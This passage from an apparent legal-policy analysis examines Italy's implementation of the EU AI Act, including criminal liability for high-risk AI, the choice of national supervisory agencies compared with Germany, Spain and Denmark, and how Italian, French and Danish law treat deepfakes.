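Technology companies' objections to the draft deserve an answer, even though the companies have an interest in weaker liability rules, since their staff could go to prison.

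They objected first that the offence took effect some 14 months before the first of the EU's postponed high-risk duties and 22 months before those for medical devices. Tuffarelli and La Porta (2026) explain that the EU postponed these duties so that technical standards and guidance would be ready. It seems unfair to threaten engineers with prison while the EU is still working out what they must do.

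The delay offers some protection because, as Tuffarelli and La Porta show, it also covers the Act's rules on which systems count as high-risk. Until those rules apply, a court would struggle to find that a system is legally high-risk or that the Act prescribes any measures for it. But a prosecutor in the Milan case might argue that EU medical device law already prescribes the missing test, and a defendant should not have to wait for a judge to settle this. A state that wants to copy the offence should bring it into force on the same dates as the EU duties.

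The missing technical standards create a further problem, because they are supposed to turn the Act's requirements, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, into tests an engineer can run. The gross negligence threshold partly answers this objection, since an engineer who makes a reasonable choice under uncertainty is not grossly negligent. Rinaldini accepts that threshold but fears that courts could interpret it so broadly that companies become liable for almost any failure.

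Businesses also wanted a safe harbour, a guarantee that those who comply with the AI Act will not be punished. The government modelled the gross negligence rule on a 2017 law on medical liability, which protects doctors who follow official guidelines from punishment for lack of skill. Rijo's description of Article 437-bis includes no comparable protection. In principle a compliant company does not need one, because it has not omitted a prescribed measure. Adding a safe harbour would still be sensible once the standards exist, because it would settle the argument over "suitable" measures before a long trial.

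The government made one important concession before approving the final text on 4 August 2026. The draft treated professional users like manufacturers, so a hospital could have faced charges, for gross negligence as well as intent, over technical measures that only the manufacturer controls. The final text gives professional users a separate rule that applies only if they intentionally omit human oversight.

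That should also ease a concern Maiello (2025) raised before the draft appeared, that heavy use of AI could lead to a new kind of defensive medicine, in which doctors act to avoid prosecution. A doctor who uses the tool and checks its results now has little to fear from Article 437-bis. A manufacturer has more reason to worry, because it is still liable for gross negligence after the August change.

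### How much a divided market might cost

Critics' strongest economic claim is that national rules will make companies avoid some countries. Hogan Lovells warns of unnecessary barriers and cites Mario Draghi's report on EU competitiveness, which criticised overlapping technology laws. Rinaldini argues that punishing every technical error would have discouraged innovation and driven the most careful companies out of the market, though the decree does not go that far. Both are making predictions, and neither estimates the cost or names a product that a company has withheld from Italy. The decree has been in force for two months, which is too short to judge its effects.

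The predictions are more plausible for rules that force a company to change its product, such as a national label or an age check, because the cost grows with each state that chooses a different design. Article 437-bis mostly adds costs for legal advice, record-keeping and perhaps insurance. Rinaldini thinks a company with no high-risk systems may only need to document that fact, while one that makes or uses them must assign responsibilities, check its suppliers and train its staff. These costs are hardest on small manufacturers, which have fewer sales to spread them over. A start-up with one diagnostic tool could reasonably decide to launch in Germany first and wait to enter Italy until courts have explained what "suitable" means.

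## How national choices compare on supervisors and deepfakes

The AI Act requires every member state to name supervisors and set fines, so Italy can be compared directly with its neighbours. The Act requires little more than a label on deepfakes, and Italy, France and Denmark have each tried to go further in a different way.

### Italy's two agencies

Italy's Law 132/2025 gave the AI Act's supervisory roles to two existing bodies. The Agenzia per l'Italia Digitale (AgID), which helps public offices go digital, is the notifying authority. The Agenzia per la Cybersicurezza Nazionale (ACN), the national cybersecurity agency, is the main market surveillance authority and Italy's contact point for the EU. Both are under the prime minister's authority.

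The choice was practical because both agencies already had technical staff, while a new independent authority would have needed a budget and the law allowed almost no new spending. The choice also kept supervision close to the government, which treats AI as a matter of industrial strategy and national security.

The Garante, the data protection authority, had wanted the role. In March 2024, a month before the cabinet approved the bill, it told Parliament and the government that it already had the necessary expertise and independence, and that AI and data protection were closely linked. In the Senate, the PD also argued that the supervisor should be independent. Their objection is strongest where the state itself uses AI. Software that decides who receives public benefits is high-risk under the Act, so ACN, an agency under the prime minister, will have to check systems run by other parts of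 the government.

The supervision decree spread supervision across more authorities. Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act* shows that the final text leaves high-risk AI in finance to three independent regulators: the Banca d'Italia for banking, Consob for securities markets and IVASS for insurance. According to the Italian government's explanatory report on the July 2026 draft, the Banca d'Italia supervises credit scoring and IVASS supervises the pricing of life and health insurance. The AI Act currently lists no high-risk use specific to securities markets, so Consob seems to have no high-risk uses to supervise yet.

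The Garante got part of what it wanted. It supervises high-risk systems used in policing, migration and border control, the courts, and elections, including biometric systems used for those purposes. ACN handles most of the rest.

An Italian bank could therefore deal with three supervisors. The Banca d'Italia would check its credit-scoring system, ACN would check its hiring software, and the Garante would enforce data protection law for both. For AI inside a regulated product, such as the Munich company's brain-scan software, ACN would under the draft inspect jointly with the authority that already supervises the product. If the two disagreed about who was in charge, the industry ministry would call a meeting to settle it.

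All the AI supervisors can demand information, inspect companies without warning and impose fines. The AI Act requires most of these powers, so they add little to a company's duties. Companies in Italy face an extra burden because they must deal with several bodies, which the decree tries to limit by requiring those bodies to share information.

The Italian government sent the draft of these rules to Parliament on 3 July 2026 without waiting for the opinions of the Garante, or even of AgID and ACN, and, citing urgency, asked the committees to start work. Paolucci's *Fundamental Rights Authorities and the AI Act* points out that Italy had also missed an earlier deadline, 2 November 2024, by which each member state had to publish a list of the bodies that protect fundamental rights. These bodies may ask to see documents about high-risk systems.

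### Whether the agencies are independent enough

Article 70 of the AI Act requires supervisors to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". The GDPR goes further and requires "complete independence". In *Commission v Germany* (2010), the Court of Justice held that the mere risk of political influence was enough to breach the same requirement in the older data protection directive. ACN would almost certainly fail that test, because the prime minister appoints and can dismiss its director.

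The AI Act applies the stricter standard only to policing, migration, the courts and elections. States must assign supervision of these areas to a data protection authority or a body with equivalent guarantees. Italy has assigned it to the Garante, so the decree fixes what would have been the clearest breach.

For everything else, the Act allows the supervisor to be a government agency. Its independence depends on whether ministers stay out of individual cases, which is hard to judge because ACN has had its new powers for only six weeks. The design is still a concern because Law 132/2025 tells AgID to promote AI as well as oversee the bodies that certify it, and gives ACN a similar role in promoting AI for cybersecurity. An agency that the government also judges by how fast AI spreads has a reason to be lenient. A fixed term for ACN's director, with dismissal only for serious misconduct,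 would be a simple remedy.

### Germany, Spain and Denmark

Germany was also late, but its law is much narrower. The Bundestag passed the implementation law (KI-MIG) in June 2026, and it took effect on 29 July. Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026) lists the law's subjects as authorities, support for innovation and fines. The German government presented the law as lean supervision that adds as little as possible to the Act. It has no equivalent of Italy's rules on doctors, lawyers or children.

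Germany's main supervisor is the Bundesnetzagentur, which already regulates telecoms, energy and railways. In *KI-MIG*, TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, welcomed concentrating supervision there but wanted the agency to build up capacity quickly. Having one main office to call helps companies only if that office has enough people who understand AI.

Germany's choice is closer to Italy's than it looks. The Bundesnetzagentur falls under the economy ministry, and in 2021 the Court of Justice ruled that Germany had not given it enough independence as an energy regulator. The government's 2025 draft planned an independent chamber inside the agency to supervise AI in policing, migration and the courts, over the objections of the data protection authorities. Italy's use of the Garante is more convincing in these areas, because the Garante's independence does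 not depend on internal separation within a larger agency.

Spain moved first, creating a dedicated agency, the Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial (AESIA), in 2023, before the AI Act was final. AESIA is attached to the ministry for digital transformation, so it too is close to the government. In March 2025 the Spanish cabinet approved a draft AI governance law that would make AESIA the main supervisor and leave sensitive areas to other bodies, including the data protection agency and the council that governs the judiciary.

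Most of the Spanish draft only implements the Act. Its fines for unlabelled deepfakes, for example, enforce a duty that the Act already imposes. Two provisions go further. The Act sets only maximum fines, but the draft also sets minimums, starting at €7.5 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, with lower amounts possible for small firms. The draft would also let a supervisor provisionally take an AI system off the Spanish market after a serious incident, such as a death, a power it calls "digital withdrawal".

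Neither provision would change how a company must build its product. The Act already lets supervisors withdraw dangerous systems, so the withdrawal rule would mainly make that power quicker to use and more visible. The minimum fines are more questionable, because penalties must be proportionate and a high minimum could prevent a supervisor from imposing a small fine for a minor breach.

Denmark's implementation law of May 2025 punishes breaches of the AI Act's bans with fines, not prison. The fines are criminal in form because Danish law generally leaves fines to the courts, which Article 99(9) of the Act allows. Denmark therefore adapted its penalties to its own court system, whereas Italy's Article 437-bis, which carries prison terms, was a political choice.

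### Three approaches to deepfakes

Italy's offence, Article 612-quater of the criminal code, has been in force since October 2025. It applies to anyone who causes "unjust harm" to a person by spreading images, videos or voices without that person's consent. The content must have been falsified or altered with AI and be capable of deceiving people about whether it is genuine. The penalty is one to five years in prison. Prosecutors normally need a complaint from the victim, as Vaccari (2025) explains in *Gli attuali profili penalistici dell'intelligenza artificiale alla luce della legge n. 132/2025*. They can act without one if, for instance, the victim is incapacitated by age or illness, or is a public authority targeted because of its functions.

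The harm requirement is the most difficult element. Picotti, in *I contenuti penali della legge sull'intelligenza artificiale*, argues that courts should interpret it broadly, to cover more than financial damage to the victim. But the harm must actually occur, and the offender must have intended it. Picotti also takes a broad view of what AI can falsify, including clips generated from scratch as well as altered recordings.

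France already had an offence of publishing a montage of someone's words or image without consent. Its SREN law of May 2024, on the security and regulation of the digital space, extended this to content generated by an algorithm. The offence applies if the content is not obviously artificial and carries no express label. The maximum penalty is one year in prison and a €15,000 fine, or two years and €45,000 if the offender publishes the content online. A separate offence covers sexual deepfakes, even if they are labelled, with a maximum of three years and €75,000 for online publication. Neither offence requires proof of harm.

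Denmark's government wants to give people a right over their own likeness instead. Its bill would amend the Copyright Act to ban sharing realistic digital imitations of another person's appearance or voice without consent, and would give performers additional protection against imitations of their performances. In an earlier draft, the protection lasted until 50 years after a person's death, according to EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, presented the bill on 8 October 2026 and hoped it would take effect at New Year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). The government had earlier aimed for March and then July 2026.

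Satire remains legal unless it is misinformation that poses serious dangers to others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). Stampe admitted that the line would be hard to draw and left it to the courts.

Copyright is an unusual basis for such a right, because it traditionally helps creators share and sell their work through licences, while the Danish bill is meant to stop sharing. A question in the Danish parliament, recorded in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del* (2025), cited the legal scholar Bernt Hugenholtz, who considers copyright the wrong framework. The argument for using it is practical. In Tech Policy Press' *Denmark leads EU push to copyright faces in fight against deepfakes*, Danish experts said that requests to large platforms to remove content rarely work, but that artists have had more success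 than ordinary people.

### One cloned voice in three countries

Suppose a man clones the voice of his neighbour, a nursery teacher, and posts a clip in a local online group. In the clip, she seems to admit hitting a child. He doesn't label it as AI-generated, and the nursery suspends her.

| | Italy | France | Denmark, under the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must she show harm? | Yes, for a conviction | No, for a conviction | No, for removal |
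| Penalty for the man | One to five years in prison | Up to two years in prison and €45,000 | None |
| Removal | Seizure by a court or a notice to the platform | Court order or a notice to the platform | Notice to the platform or a court order |
| Compensation | In the criminal trial or a civil case | In the criminal trial or a civil case | In a civil case |

In Italy she would have a strong case, because the suspension is a clear harm. She would normally have three months to file a complaint. If the nursery had recognised the fake at once and nobody else had believed it, Italian prosecutors might have no crime to charge, but French prosecutors would still have one. The French offence is therefore easier to prove, although Italy's carries a much longer sentence.

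Denmark's bill would not punish the person responsible for a deepfake. Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*, a law firm's commentary on an earlier draft, explains that victims would have to bring a civil case themselves. Other Danish laws, such as those on defamation, might still apply.

The Danish bill would help a victim most with removal, especially if she doesn't know who posted the clip. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, anyone can notify a platform of illegal content, but the notice must explain why it is illegal. An Italian victim would have to describe the harm and the deception, while a Danish one could write that the voice imitates hers and that she never agreed to it. A platform employee can check that much more easily than whether a crime was committed. The main weakness is that the right to removal applies only in Denmark, as the Danish culture ministry (Kulturministeriet)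 acknowledges, so the clip could stay online in Sweden.

A label could change the outcome in all three countries. If the man had clearly marked the clip as AI-generated, he would have committed no offence under the French rule on ordinary deepfakes. An Italian court would have to ask whether the clip could still deceive anyone. Denmark's earlier draft required a likelihood of confusion, which a label might remove. The European Commission saw this problem in the draft, according to COMMUNIA (2026), a group that campaigns for broader public access to culture. This is a gap because people can keep sharing a humiliating clip after someone cuts off the label, and a fake can be degrading even when everybody knows it is fake.

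The Commission was also concerned that the draft would make platforms filter uploads for imitations of performances, which could disrupt the internal market. However, according to IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), the Commission sent only "comments" in February 2026, not a detailed opinion like the one Italy received. Denmark's idea was so far easier to reconcile with EU law than parts of the Italian bill. A removal right still burdens platforms, which must apply a different test in Denmark than elsewhere, but they already handle national differences in what speech is illegal.

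### What EU law covers

The AI Act wouldn't help the teacher much. Article 50(4) has required deployers to disclose deepfakes since August 2026, but the neighbour acted privately, so he was not a deployer and had no duty to label the clip. The French offence fills this gap by punishing private individuals who spread unlabelled fakes. It does not conflict with the Act, which leaves such conduct to national law. A label would not settle whether spreading the clip was lawful, because Article 50 covers disclosure, not consent.

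The EU has acted more firmly on sexual deepfakes. On 16 June 2026, the European Parliament approved a ban on the AI systems that produce them (Kammer, 2026, *EU-Parlament beschließt Verbot von KI für sexualisierte Deepfakes*). The ban has applied since 2 December as part of the Digital Omnibus. Unlike a national offence, it targets these "nudification" apps before anyone misuses them and applies across the single market. A national ban on selling such apps would also have been legally doubtful. But the EU ban does not cover cloned voices used to make false, non-sexual statements.

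A second EU law, Directive 2024/1385 on violence against women, covers people who share sexual deepfakes. It requires every state to make sharing them a crime by June 2027 if it is likely to cause serious harm. Picotti warns that Italy's offence, Article 612-quater, may fall short because it applies only if harm has actually occurred. Italy legislated early and set a higher maximum sentence than the directive requires, but it may still have to amend the offence to protect victims the directive covers.
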